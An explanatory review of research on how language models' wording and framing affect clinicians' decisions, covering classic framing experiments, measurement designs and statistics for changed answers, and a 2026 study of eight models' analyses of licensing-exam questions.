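# How language models' explanations and wording change clinicians' decisions

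## What framing is, and how a model's text reaches a clinical decision

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and then write fluent answers to questions. Doctors use them to draft notes, search medical knowledge and get a second opinion on a diagnosis or treatment. A doctor who asks a model for advice reads its answer and then makes a decision about a patient. Psychologists have known for more than forty years that such decisions depend partly on framing, which is the way a writer words or presents information, as distinct from the information itself. Research on framing by language models is young and takes most of its concepts from experiments that did not involve computers.

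In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) report that two-thirds of American physicians use language models and that one in five routinely consult them for second opinions. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to how often a model's advice comes before a decision, because many physicians use language models as "AI scribes", which draft visit notes, or as features of the hospital's record system, and can use either without asking for advice. Others go directly to platforms for physicians that draw on clinical sources. Wu and colleagues cite an industry estimate that more than 100 million Americans would receive care in 2025 from a physician who had used such a platform.

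In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the United States medical licensing examination, read a language model's analysis, and could then revise their answers. One question concerned a patient with a build-up of earwax. A participant chose the correct answer, reasoning that the patient heard well and had no other health problems. The model's analysis described earwax as a common condition that can cause hearing loss, discomfort or other symptoms, and added that, although the patient reported hearing well, the wax "may be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss". The analysis contained no new finding about the patient, but the participant switched to a wrong answer and gave the possibility of unknown hearing loss as the reason.

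### The parts of a model's paragraph

A paragraph like that one can influence a reader in several ways. If it recommends an answer, the reader may adopt it. It also offers facts, here that earwax can impair hearing, which a reader might have forgotten and would be right to weigh. The word "may" expresses a degree of certainty. The sentence emphasizes hearing loss by ending on it and by putting the patient's own report of good hearing in a subordinate clause. The wording can also cause alarm, since "undiagnosed hearing loss" sounds like something a doctor has missed. "A slight hearing loss that the patient has not noticed" would be less alarming.

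Only emphasis and wording are pure framing, because a writer can change them without changing any claim. The recommended answer, the facts and the omission of a fact are all content. Better wording cannot make up for leaving out a test the patient needs. Wu and colleagues compared the recommendations of 31 models with specialists' ratings on 100 real consultations and found potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Failures to recommend something necessary made up 76.6% of the severe errors.

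Whether stated certainty counts as framing is disputed. Suppose a model writes "almost certainly" where it is right 95 times in 100, and "possibly" where it is right half the time. A reader who gives more weight to "almost certainly" is then using information about the model's accuracy. But a model's wording may not match its accuracy. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, point out that a language model can make an explanation more or less persuasive independently of the model's confidence. A confident phrase is then only a matter of style, and the reader cannot tell this from the text alone.

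In practice it is hard to change only the framing. Marusich and colleagues warn that texts rarely differ in persuasiveness alone, since more persuasive texts also tend to use exaggerated language. An example from Cheng and colleagues changes the facts as well as the framing. In it, a physician reads either that "70% of patients improve" or that "30% of patients experience adverse effects", which they treat as two descriptions of identical data. But a patient can improve and still suffer an adverse effect, or do neither, so a physician who hesitates after reading the second statement may be responding to new information. The equivalent of "70% improve" is "30% do not improve".

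### The disease problem

A clean demonstration of framing needs two descriptions of the same facts. In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine an outbreak that would kill 600 people unless the authorities acted, and to choose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose Program A. A separate group of 155 read the same story with the programs described by deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. Only 22% chose C and 78% chose D, although C is the same program as A, and D the same as B. Tversky and Kahneman mention seeing this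 reversal among physicians as well, but they give no figures.

Their explanation comes from prospect theory, their own account of how people choose under risk. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each additional life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. In the theory, a chance *p* of an outcome *x* is worth *w(p)* × *v(x)*, where *v* is the subjective value of the outcome and *w* is the weight a person gives to the probability. Suppose, for illustration, that subjective value grows with the square root of the number of lives and that people take probabilities at face value. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, about 8.2, so people prefer the certain option. Counting deaths instead changes the reference point but not the outcomes. The 400 certain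 deaths then weigh √400, or 20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths weighs about 16.3, so people prefer the gamble.

Prospect theory also includes loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Cheng and colleagues see a pattern consistent with loss aversion in the earwax case, where the possibility of missing a hearing loss carried great weight.

The choices in the disease problem break the rule that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. Tversky and Kahneman call this rule invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). Most theories of rational choice assume this rule without stating it. In their 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" for the reader's mental picture of the options, and they held that the reader's norms, habits and character shape this picture along with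 the text. Two doctors can therefore read the same paragraph and respond differently.

### Surgery or radiation

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues reported the classic medical experiment on framing in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). They asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some respondents read how many people would live and others read how many would die, as follows.

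| Of 100 patients | Surgery: survival wording | Surgery: mortality wording | Radiation: survival wording | Radiation: mortality wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During or soon after treatment | 90 live | 10 die | all live | none die |
| By the end of one year | 68 alive | 32 dead | 77 alive | 23 dead |
| By the end of five years | 34 alive | 66 dead | 22 alive | 78 dead |

Surgery was more attractive under the survival wording in all three groups. Tversky and Kahneman, describing the experiment in 1986, reported that 18% of respondents overall preferred radiation under the survival wording and 44% under the mortality wording. For the physicians alone, *Puzzle*, a short teaching page from Statistics.com, gives 84% choosing surgery under the survival wording and 50% under the mortality wording. These figures are second-hand, and the page calls the respondents surgeons, whereas McNeil and colleagues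 wrote of physicians. It also reduces the problem to deaths in the first month. But the figures are consistent with Tversky and Kahneman's remark that the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for clinic patients.

McNeil and colleagues also varied whether respondents knew which treatment was which, and respondents chose surgery more often when they knew. Naming the treatments changes the content rather than the framing, because a physician who sees the word "surgery" can draw on what they already know about operations.

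Positive wording can make people more cautious or less. In the disease problem, describing outcomes as lives saved made people more cautious. In the lung cancer problem, describing outcomes in terms of survival made them more willing to accept surgery, the option with the immediate risk of death. The usual explanation is that going from no deaths to 10 in 100 feels like a larger change than going from 100 survivors to 90. The effect of a frame therefore depends on which number it makes prominent.

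In *Numbers do not add up!*, Macchi and Zulato (2021) doubt that the lung cancer result shows a bias about risk. They first repeated the experiment with 150 students, 50 of them in medicine, and got a larger effect: 81.3% chose surgery under the survival wording and 20.0% under the mortality wording. The difference was also significant among the medical students. But several participants complained about the numbers. They had not seen that each figure included the one before, so they added 10, 32 and 66 and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. Macchi and Zulato rewrote the mortality version so that 10 patients die during treatment, "22 more" within a year and "34 more" within five years. With 180 new students, the effect appeared in the old format but not in the new one.

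This is a serious objection to the lung cancer problem, but it doesn't apply to the disease problem, which has no running totals to misread. It also matters less for medical practice than it might seem to, since a doctor who misreads badly laid-out figures has still made a different choice because of the presentation.

The psychologist Gigerenzer (2014) objects on other grounds, arguing that speakers choose their frames for a reason. A doctor who says that 90% of patients survive an operation is hinting that the operation is a good idea, and a listener who takes the hint has understood correctly. Logically equivalent statements can therefore carry different messages. If Gigerenzer is right, some framing effects among people occur because listeners correctly infer what the speaker means. Whether a reader should make the same kind of inference from a language model's framing depends on whether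 the model's choice of frame is related to the facts of the case. The same problem arises with the certainty a model states.

Other evidence on doctors is mixed. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) describes a postal survey in which doctors in Geneva and recently hospitalized patients judged a new drug from the results of an imaginary trial. Some read that 96% of patients survived on the new drug and 94% on the old one, others that 4% died instead of 6%, and others only the relative reduction in deaths, which for these figures is one third. The framing bias was about as large in the doctors as in the patients. Siminoff and Fetting, in *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, studied how 100 patients and physicians decided on additional treatment for breast cancer, and found no significant link between the framing of outcomes and the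 treatment chosen. Real decisions are better evidence than imaginary ones, but the physicians in that study tended to frame outcomes in similar ways, which left little chance of detecting an effect.

Doctors also frame information for one another. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of research on emergency teams, gives the example of a patient handover, where the account from the team bringing the patient in shapes how the receiving team evaluates the case. A clinician reading a model's summary of a patient's record is in much the same position as the receiving team.

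### Automation bias, anchoring and authority

Framing is one of several reasons a doctor might change a decision after reading a model's text. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Wu and colleagues note that this bias is more dangerous when a model is usually right, because people then have less reason to look for the occasional error.

Anchoring is the pull of one early or prominent piece of information on a later judgment. Another participant in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues gave up a correct answer about cervical cancer after fixating on a single phrase in the model's analysis, about disruption of the normal cell cycle.

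Deference to authority means giving an opinion extra weight because of its source. Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants explained their changes by writing that they considered the model a reliable or expert source.

Automation bias and deference to authority could both affect clinicians even if the model gave only the letter of its preferred answer. Anchoring depends more on what the text emphasizes. Clinicians may therefore change a decision for reasons other than the wording, so researchers need ways to measure the change and separate its causes. Clinicians can also influence models, though that is a separate subject. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, found that language models were swayed more often by a specialist's opinion than by the same opinion from a medical student.

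## How researchers measure a changed decision

In a two-stage design, a person decides alone, reads the model's text, and may then revise the decision. The participant who gave up a correct answer about earwax was in a study of this kind. If the experimenters had recorded only the final answer, they could not have distinguished this participant from anyone else who got the question wrong.

### Answering twice

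Cheng and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were, both before and after they read the model's analysis. Participants then saw the correct answer before explaining in writing why they had changed their minds. This order is a weakness, since people who have just learned that they were wrong may look for something to blame.

Each participant's first answer is the baseline for their second, so differences in knowledge between participants matter less. The design also measures trust without relying on self-reports. As Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, researchers can count how often people abandon their first choice when the AI disagrees with it. Self-reports are a poor substitute for this count. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor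 and colleagues, 2023), intensive-care doctors' ratings of how useful they had found a system's explanations did not correlate with how closely they had followed its advice.

The main problem with the two-stage design is that people also revise their answers when no model has advised them. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, asked students working without a model to write down a first diagnosis for each of four fictional cases, think of alternatives, weigh the evidence and then settle on a final diagnosis. The students changed their diagnosis in 17% of cases. They corrected 30 wrong diagnoses, but they also changed 40 right ones, roughly a tenth of all diagnoses, to wrong ones. Merely asking them again would probably have produced fewer changes, because the exercise pushed them to look for alternatives.

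Reconsidering a case can also improve accuracy. *Think twice* (2020), a summary on the American patient-safety website PSNet, describes an experiment in which internal medicine physicians in Switzerland became more accurate after returning to a case, whichever type of reflection they used. Researchers therefore can't assume that clinicians rarely revise their decisions without advice, or that such revisions cancel each other out.

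A comparison group that answers twice without reading anything from a model would show how often clinicians change their decisions on their own. Researchers could subtract that rate from the rate in the group that reads the model's text. For example, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015), in *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, had 47 medical residents diagnose 16 cases and then gave them the chance to reconsider each one. Cheng and colleagues had no such comparison group, so an unknown share of the changes they counted would have happened anyway.

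Clinicians can change a large share of their decisions even without receiving suggestions. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians changed their first diagnosis 50% of the time when they received diagnostic suggestions and 46.9% of the time when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. A researcher with only the first figure might have credited the suggestions with changing half of all diagnoses.

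A first answer may also anchor the second, because people can be reluctant to change an answer they have committed to. Spillner and colleagues describe three earlier experiments in which people decided before seeing an AI's recommendation. In one, people who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI than people who saw its recommendation immediately. In another, deciding first improved the joint performance of person and AI. In the third, it was one of several procedures that reduced over-reliance. The two-stage design may therefore underestimate how much a model's text sways a doctor who reads it before forming an opinion.

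### Comparing separate groups

Researchers can instead randomly choose which clinicians see the text, then compare the two groups' decisions. To study framing, they give each group a different wording, as McNeil and colleagues did with survival and mortality. Each clinician answers only once, so none has an earlier answer to defend, and second thoughts affect both groups alike.

The drawback of using separate groups is that researchers can't see whose decisions the text changed. Suppose 46% of answers are correct in the group without the text and 60% in the group with it. The text may have helped 14 in every 100 participants and harmed none, or it may have helped 54 and harmed 40. Both possibilities fit the data, and a hospital would want to know which was true. Separate groups also require more participants, because differences in skill between clinicians add noise to the comparison.

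Some experiments put every doctor through all the conditions, with different patients in each. Nagendran and colleagues had 86 doctors prescribe for 16 patients each. Every doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI's suggested doses, and some with the AI's doses and an explanation. The researchers then compared prescriptions for the same patient by doctors who had seen different information.

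In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice, more than half of them in medicine. In 189 trials, researchers randomized people. Each person stayed in one condition in 124 of these and went through several conditions in sequence in the other 65. In another 52 trials, researchers randomized individual decisions. The remaining design, used in 21 trials, had two stages and no randomization. Participants answered without advice and then with it, so there was no randomized control group whose change in answers could be subtracted from theirs.

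### The before-and-after table

In a two-stage experiment, people answer each question before and after reading a model's text, and a small table can summarize the results. In an invented example with 100 trials, where a trial is one person answering one question both times, 46 answers are correct at first. After the person reads the text, 3 of those correct answers become wrong and 17 wrong answers become correct.

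| | Correct after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 43 | 3 | 46 |
| Wrong before | 17 | 37 | 54 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The 3 trials in the top row are harmful changes, in which a correct answer was revised to an incorrect one. The 17 in the second row are helpful changes, from an incorrect answer to a correct one. The harmful change rate is 3% of all trials and the helpful change rate is 17%. The net effect is the helpful rate minus the harmful rate, or 14 percentage points, which equals the rise in accuracy from 46% to 60%.

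But only people who start with a correct answer can make a harmful change. Three harmful changes out of 46 correct first answers is 6.5%, more than twice the rate for all trials. Likewise, 17 helpful changes out of 54 wrong first answers is 31.5%. The choice of denominator matters most when comparing groups with different skill levels. If experts started with 90 correct answers in 100 and lost 6.5% of them, their harmful change rate would be 5.9% of all trials. They would seem nearly twice as easy to mislead as the people in the table, even though both groups abandoned correct answers at the same rate.

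A third possible denominator is the number of changes. Lambe and colleagues reported that 57% of changed diagnoses went from right to wrong. This figure shows the direction of the changes, but not how many diagnoses the students changed.

The change rate is the share of all trials in which the answer changed. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the sum of the harmful and helpful rates, here 20%. When a question has several options, people can also switch from one wrong answer to another. If 8 of the 37 people who were wrong both times had done this, the change rate would be 28%. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the average change rate was 27.58%, and about 7.5% of trials must have been switches between wrong answers, because the harmful and helpful rates don't add up to the total. These switches don't affect accuracy, but they can matter to a patient when one wrong diagnosis leads to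 a more dangerous treatment than another. Researchers don't always count them. The 70 changes that Lambe and colleagues reported were all corrected or spoiled diagnoses, although students who write in their own answers can presumably replace one mistake with another.

The measured effect also depends on how results are averaged across models. Cheng and colleagues' overall rates are averages of eight models' rates, with each model counted equally regardless of its number of trials. This gives a net effect of about 14.5 percentage points, but when all trials are pooled, accuracy rose by 11.8 points.

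To check whether a net effect could be due to chance, researchers can use McNemar's test, which counts only the answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum. For the invented experiment it is (17 − 3)² / (17 + 3), or 9.8, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. A significant result means that accuracy differed between the two answers, but the model's text may not have caused the difference, since second thoughts could have the same effect.

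### Confidence and belief

People can be influenced without changing their answer, so many experiments also ask for a probability. Some measure a confidence shift, which is the change in how sure people are of the answer they chose. Others measure a belief shift, which is the change in the probability people give to one fixed answer, regardless of which answer they choose.

Suppose a doctor is 70% sure that a patient needs treatment and, after reading a model's text, becomes 60% sure that the patient does not. The doctor's confidence has fallen by 10 points, but their belief that the patient needs treatment has fallen by 30 points, from 70% to 40%. If the doctor had ended up 70% sure that the patient did not need treatment, that belief would have fallen by 40 points with no change in confidence.

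Researchers can calculate a participant's belief in each option from their confidence in the chosen answer when there are two options, but not when there are five. Someone who is 60% sure of option B may have divided the remaining 40% among the other four in any way. Cheng and colleagues asked for confidence in the chosen answer but described the results as changes in belief. Their measure would show no change for a participant who switched answers and was as sure of the new one as of the old.

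Another advantage of belief shifts is that researchers can compare them with the shift the evidence justifies. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the patient has the disease as if not. Suppose a doctor gives pneumonia a 30% chance, which is odds of 3 to 7. A model then reports pneumonia, which it does four times as often in patients who have it as in patients who don't. The doctor's odds should rise to 12 to 7, or a 63% chance.

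Real people often move less than that, or more. Cheng and colleagues describe a formula from the economist David Grether that captures such departures. For two possibilities it comes to

odds after = (odds before)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

where α and β both equal 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. A β below 1 means that the person gives new evidence too little weight, and an α below 1 means that they give too little weight to what they believed before. If the doctor in the example moved only to 45%, and α were 1, β would be about 0.47.

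*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an economics paper on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, describes a study of professional radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues that found errors of this sort. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and neglected the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. When a radiologist and an AI examine the same X-ray, the AI's opinion partly repeats what the radiologist already knows, so it should change the radiologist's judgment less than an independent opinion would. On average, AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance.

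This benchmark is hard to apply to a paragraph written by a language model, because usually nobody knows how much more often the model writes such a paragraph when the diagnosis is right than when it is wrong. Researchers can still compare how much two wordings of the same content shift clinicians' beliefs.

### Calibration and adherence

People are well calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy, so that 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are correct. A model's text can improve accuracy but worsen calibration. In the invented experiment, accuracy rose from 46% to 60%. If average confidence also rose from 60% to 80%, participants' overconfidence grew from 14 points to 20. Overconfidence on some answers can also cancel out underconfidence on others in an average, so researchers usually group answers by stated confidence and check the accuracy of each group. This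 takes far more answers than the six or so that each participant gave in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

Adherence means deciding as the model advised, whether it was right or wrong. It is most useful when researchers report it separately for right and wrong advice. Suppose a model is right in 80 cases out of 100, and doctors follow it in 72 of those 80 cases and in 15 of the 20 where it is wrong. Overall adherence is 87%, but the doctors accepted three-quarters of the bad advice. A hospital wants a large gap between the two rates, and here they are 90% and 75%, a gap of only 15 points. Wang and Baiocchi use the term calibrated reliance for the process in which people come to agree with an algorithm more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

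Adherence to advice doesn't measure its influence, because many doctors would have made the recommended decision anyway. Wang and Baiocchi divide decisions into four classes by what the person would decide with and without the advice. An "always aligned" decision matches the advice whether or not the person sees it, and a "never aligned" decision doesn't match it in either case. A "yielding" decision matches only if the person sees the advice, and a "contrarian" decision matches only if they don't. Advice changes the decision only in the yielding and contrarian classes.

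Contrarian decisions, in which a person abandons their first choice even though the AI agrees with it, seem to be rare. Spillner and colleagues asked members of the public to predict which university students would drop out, and participants switched in only 0.68% of the cases where the AI agreed with them. The researchers therefore limited their main analysis of what makes people switch to trials in which the AI disagreed.

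If researchers assume that nobody is contrarian, even an experiment with separate groups can show how much yielding to the advice improved decisions on average. They divide the gain in correct decisions by the gain in agreement with the advice. Suppose that, for a yes-or-no decision, advice raises accuracy from 60% to 70% and agreement from 60% to 80%. Ten divided by 20 is 0.5, so accuracy rose by 50 percentage points among the decisions in which people yielded. Whether that is good depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 75% of the time and people yield without regard to whether it is right, 75 of every 100 yielding decisions become correct and 25 become wrong, which is also a gain of 50 points. With that model, the people in this example followed the advice more often but were no better than chance at choosing when to follow it.

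### Doses

Some medical decisions have no correct answer to score against. Nagendran and colleagues studied sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Experts disagree about the best doses, so the researchers could not call a change harmful or helpful. Instead, they measured how far the doses of doctors who saw advice were from the doses that other doctors chose for the same patient without it. They measured adherence as the distance between a doctor's dose and the AI's.

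Suppose doctors without advice give an average of 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI suggests 180, and a doctor who sees the suggestion gives 150. The shift from the average is 50, and the distance from the AI's dose is 30. If the AI had suggested 110 and the doctor had given 110, adherence would be perfect but the shift would be only 10. A small distance can therefore mean that the AI recommended close to what doctors were already giving.

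Nagendran and colleagues counted a difference of 50 ml in either direction as 50 ml, so increases for some patients don't cancel decreases for others. But a move away from the AI's dose also counts as much as a move towards it, and ordinary variation between doctors produces some measured shift even when the advice has no effect.

### Many answers from the same person

Most of these experiments collect several answers from each participant and give the same cases to several people. The answers aren't independent, because some people change their minds more easily than others and some cases make more people hesitate. Researchers who treat them as independent overestimate the precision of their results. Suppose 100 doctors answer 16 cases each, every doctor sees only one version of the text, and answers by the same doctor have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,600 answers then hold about as much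 information as 640 independent ones (1,600 / (1 + 15 × 0.1)).

The usual solution is a model with random effects, which here means a statistical model and not a language model. In its simplest form, for person *i* and case *j*,

log-odds of a change = b₀ + b₁ × text + uᵢ + vⱼ

The term b₁ is the effect of the text. The term uᵢ is how much more or less readily person i changes answers than the average person, and vⱼ is the same for case j. Researchers assume that uᵢ and vⱼ vary around zero and estimate how widely. Spillner and colleagues used a model with random effects for participant and task to study when people switch. They tested the overall rise in accuracy, from 65.5% to 72.3%, with McNemar's test, which treats all 3,544 pairs of answers as independent. Their statistic of 91.18 is so large that the conclusion would probably hold without that assumption, but the conclusion of a smaller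 experiment might not.

Random effects of this kind account for lasting differences between people, but not for carry-over, in which a person's experience with one case changes how they handle the next. For example, a participant who notices the model make an error may trust it less afterwards. Cheng and colleagues revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn how reliable the analyses were. Spillner and colleagues withheld this information to keep it from affecting trust.

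The experiment on diagnostic suggestions shows signs of carry-over. Physicians who received suggestions in the first of two scenarios changed their diagnoses more often than physicians who received them in the second, with odds about 1.6 times as high. The suggestions may have made the first group more willing to reconsider in the second scenario, where they had no help. If so, the suggestions also raised the 46.9% change rate measured without them, and the small difference between that rate and the 50% measured with them understates their effect.

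### Which effect to estimate

Two recent proposals try to define more exactly what experiments on advice should measure. One of them, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), is for settings where the right answer isn't known. Experimenters know the right answer in a vignette study, but in a clinic, a patient who recovers after treatment might have recovered without it, so nobody can tell whether the treatment was necessary.

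Ben-Michael and colleagues randomize, case by case, whether the decision-maker sees the AI's advice. They then compare the rates of two kinds of error with and without the advice. In medicine, these would be failing to treat a patient who needed it and treating one who did not. The first error becomes visible when an untreated patient gets worse. The second can't be observed directly, but the difference in its rate between the two groups can be calculated. Suppose untreated patients who stay well make up 55% of all patients when doctors decide alone and 60% when they see the advice. Because of the randomization, the share of patients who would stay well without treatment is the same in both groups. The additional 5 points must therefore come from a drop in needless treatment.

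A missed case and an unnecessary treatment are rarely equally bad, so the measure of risk is the share of missed cases plus *w* times the share of unnecessary treatments, where *w* is how bad an unnecessary treatment is compared with a missed case. If advice prevents 2 missed cases per 100 patients but causes 6 unnecessary treatments, it lowers the risk only if *w* is below one third. A simple net effect weights both errors equally, so it would count this advice as harmful for any disease.

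Ben-Michael and colleagues tried the method on judges in Wisconsin who were deciding whether to require cash bail. The judges agreed with an algorithm's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change. The method can also compare human decisions with those the algorithm would make alone, though it usually gives only a range for the difference. It assumes that advice on one case does not affect the decision in the next.

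Wang and Baiocchi drop this assumption and define four effects by comparing people with different histories of assistance. The invented figures below are for the twentieth case in an experiment.

| Assistance on cases 1 to 19 | Assistance on case 20 | Correct on case 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 60% |
| Never | Yes | 72% |
| Always | Yes | 66% |
| Always | No | 55% |

The immediate effect, of receiving advice for the first time, is 72 − 60, or 12 points. The habituation effect, of having had advice all along, is 66 − 72, or −6 points. They add up to the global effect, the 6-point difference between always and never having advice. The skilling effect is 55 − 60, or −5 points, meaning that people who lose the advice do worse than people who never had it. An experiment that measured only the global effect would show a modest benefit but not the decline or the loss of skill. The figures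 would not show why the decline happened. People may have come to accept the advice uncritically, or grown tired of it and begun to ignore it, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which.

To estimate all four effects, they propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Some clinicians always receive advice, some never do, some start receiving it at different points during the experiment, and the rest start with it and lose it at different points. Randomizing each case separately is simpler but can give the wrong answer. Suppose that constant exposure to a model makes people 20 points more likely to agree with it, and that the model is right on 85% of yes-or-no decisions. People who see advice on a random half of their cases become only 10 points more likely to agree. Each extra point of agreement raises accuracy by 0.7 points, because agreeing helps in 85% of cases and hurts in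 15%. A long experiment that randomized each case would therefore underestimate the effect of constant advice on accuracy by about 7 points.

The stepped design avoids this bias but needs many participants. In simulations where automation bias grew, it needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomization when carry-over was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 decision-makers, and only 51 of the 274 trials examined repeated exposure or lingering effects.

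Their framework also assumes that the algorithm recommends a single decision and does not change. This fits an experiment that shows everyone prewritten analyses better than it fits a doctor's conversation with a language model, whose answers depend on what the doctor asks and may change as the model learns the doctor's preferences.

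## What happened when medically trained people read analyses by eight models

The earwax case comes from an experiment that Cheng and colleagues published in August 2026. They were looking for what they call rhetorical misalignment, in which a model's wording leads people to worse decisions than they could have made with the same information. Participants became more accurate after reading the models' analyses, but they also gave up some correct answers, which Cheng and colleagues link to the models' language. The evidence that accuracy improved is much stronger than the evidence that wording caused participants to give up correct answers.

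The questions came from the sample sets that the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) publishes for its three stages, which run from basic science to readiness for independent practice. One is about how an antibiotic acts on bacteria, and another is about why a man with pneumonia breathes more easily after staff roll him onto his other side. The study excluded questions that depend on an image, which left 363 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer.

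Cheng and colleagues recruited 162 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paid them about $12 an hour. Participants had to report medical training or clinical experience. Each received about six randomly assigned questions, with analyses that different models had written in advance. They answered each question before and after reading the analysis, then saw the correct answer and explained any change to their own. They could also highlight the passages that had influenced them. The study produced 939 trials.

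### Accuracy and confidence

Average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Averaged across the models, participants changed their answer in 27.58% of trials and made a harmful change in 2.81%.

Confidence rose in 35.9% of trials, fell in 5.1% and stayed the same in 59.0%. It rose in more trials than the answer changed, so in at least 8% of trials participants became more confident in an answer they already had. Agreement from an AI can have this effect. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, the change in confidence was about one scale point higher when the AI confirmed a person's diagnosis than when it contradicted it, even among people who kept their diagnosis. Cheng and colleagues do not report how often the answers that gained confidence were right, so it is unclear whether the added confidence was justified.

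The eight models, all released in 2024 or 2025, differed widely in accuracy.

| Model | Model's accuracy | Change rate | Helpful change rate | Harmful change rate | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 37.8% | 25.6% | 2.4% | +23.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 93.4% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% | +20.0 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 84.5% | 31.2% | 20.0% | 1.2% | +18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.1% | 28.4% | 22.2% | 3.7% | +18.5 |
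| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.8% | 25.3% | 14.7% | 2.7% | +12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 18.0% | 10.7% | 2.7% | +8.0 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 50.0% | 30.9% | 15.1% | 6.6% | +8.6 |
| Tülu-3-8B-DPO | 50.6% | 19.0% | 10.1% | 3.2% | +7.0 |

Every model helped more often than it harmed. The five models that were right more than 80% of the time produced net gains of 12 to 23 points, and the three that were right about half the time produced gains of 7 to 9.

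### About thirty harmful changes

Cheng and colleagues do not report the number of trials for each model, so the counts below are reconstructed from their percentages. For GPT-5.1, rates of 37.8%, 25.6% and 2.4% fit 31 changes, 21 of them helpful and 2 harmful, in 82 trials. The counts are probably right, because similar reconstructions for the other models reproduce every rate in the table and the trials add up to exactly 939. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each harmful change rate.

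| Model | Trials (reconstructed) | Harmful changes (reconstructed) | 95% interval for the harmful change rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 2 | 0.3% to 8.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 80 | 0 | 0% to 4.5% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 80 | 1 | 0.0% to 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 162 | 6 | 1.4% to 7.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 | 2 | 0.3% to 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 150 | 4 | 0.7% to 6.7% |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 152 | 10 | 3.2% to 11.8% |
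| Tülu-3-8B-DPO | 158 | 5 | 1.0% to 7.2% |
| All models | 939 | 30 | 2.2% to 4.5% |

All the evidence of harm comes from about 30 changed answers, or 3.2% of trials. The published rate is slightly lower, at 2.81%, because it gives each model equal weight, and the model with the most harmful changes had nearly twice as many trials as GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's harmful change rate would have halved if one more participant had kept a correct answer after reading its analysis. Gemini had no harmful changes, but its true rate could still be above the average for all eight models.

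These intervals treat all trials as independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

The counts are too small to rank the models by harm. The widest gap is between Gemini, with no harmful changes in 80 trials, and the SFT version of Tülu, with 10 in 152. If these two models were equally harmful, a gap at least this unlikely would arise by chance about 1.7% of the time. But eight models form 28 pairs, and the most extreme pair will often look unusual even if all the models are equally harmful.

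Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The reconstructed counts include 155 helpful changes, which would raise accuracy by 13.3 points rather than 11.8. The difference may come from averaging accuracy across participants who answered different numbers of questions. Weighting each model's accuracy by its number of trials gives 69%, but Cheng and colleagues report that the models were right in 65.0% of trials. These discrepancies are too small to affect the main result, but they are a reason not to rely on the last digit of any figure.

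### When the model was right

Participants who started with a wrong answer corrected it 36.4% of the time when the model was right and 17.4% when the model was wrong. Those who started with a correct answer changed it 5.6% of the time when the model was right and 10.3% when the model was wrong.

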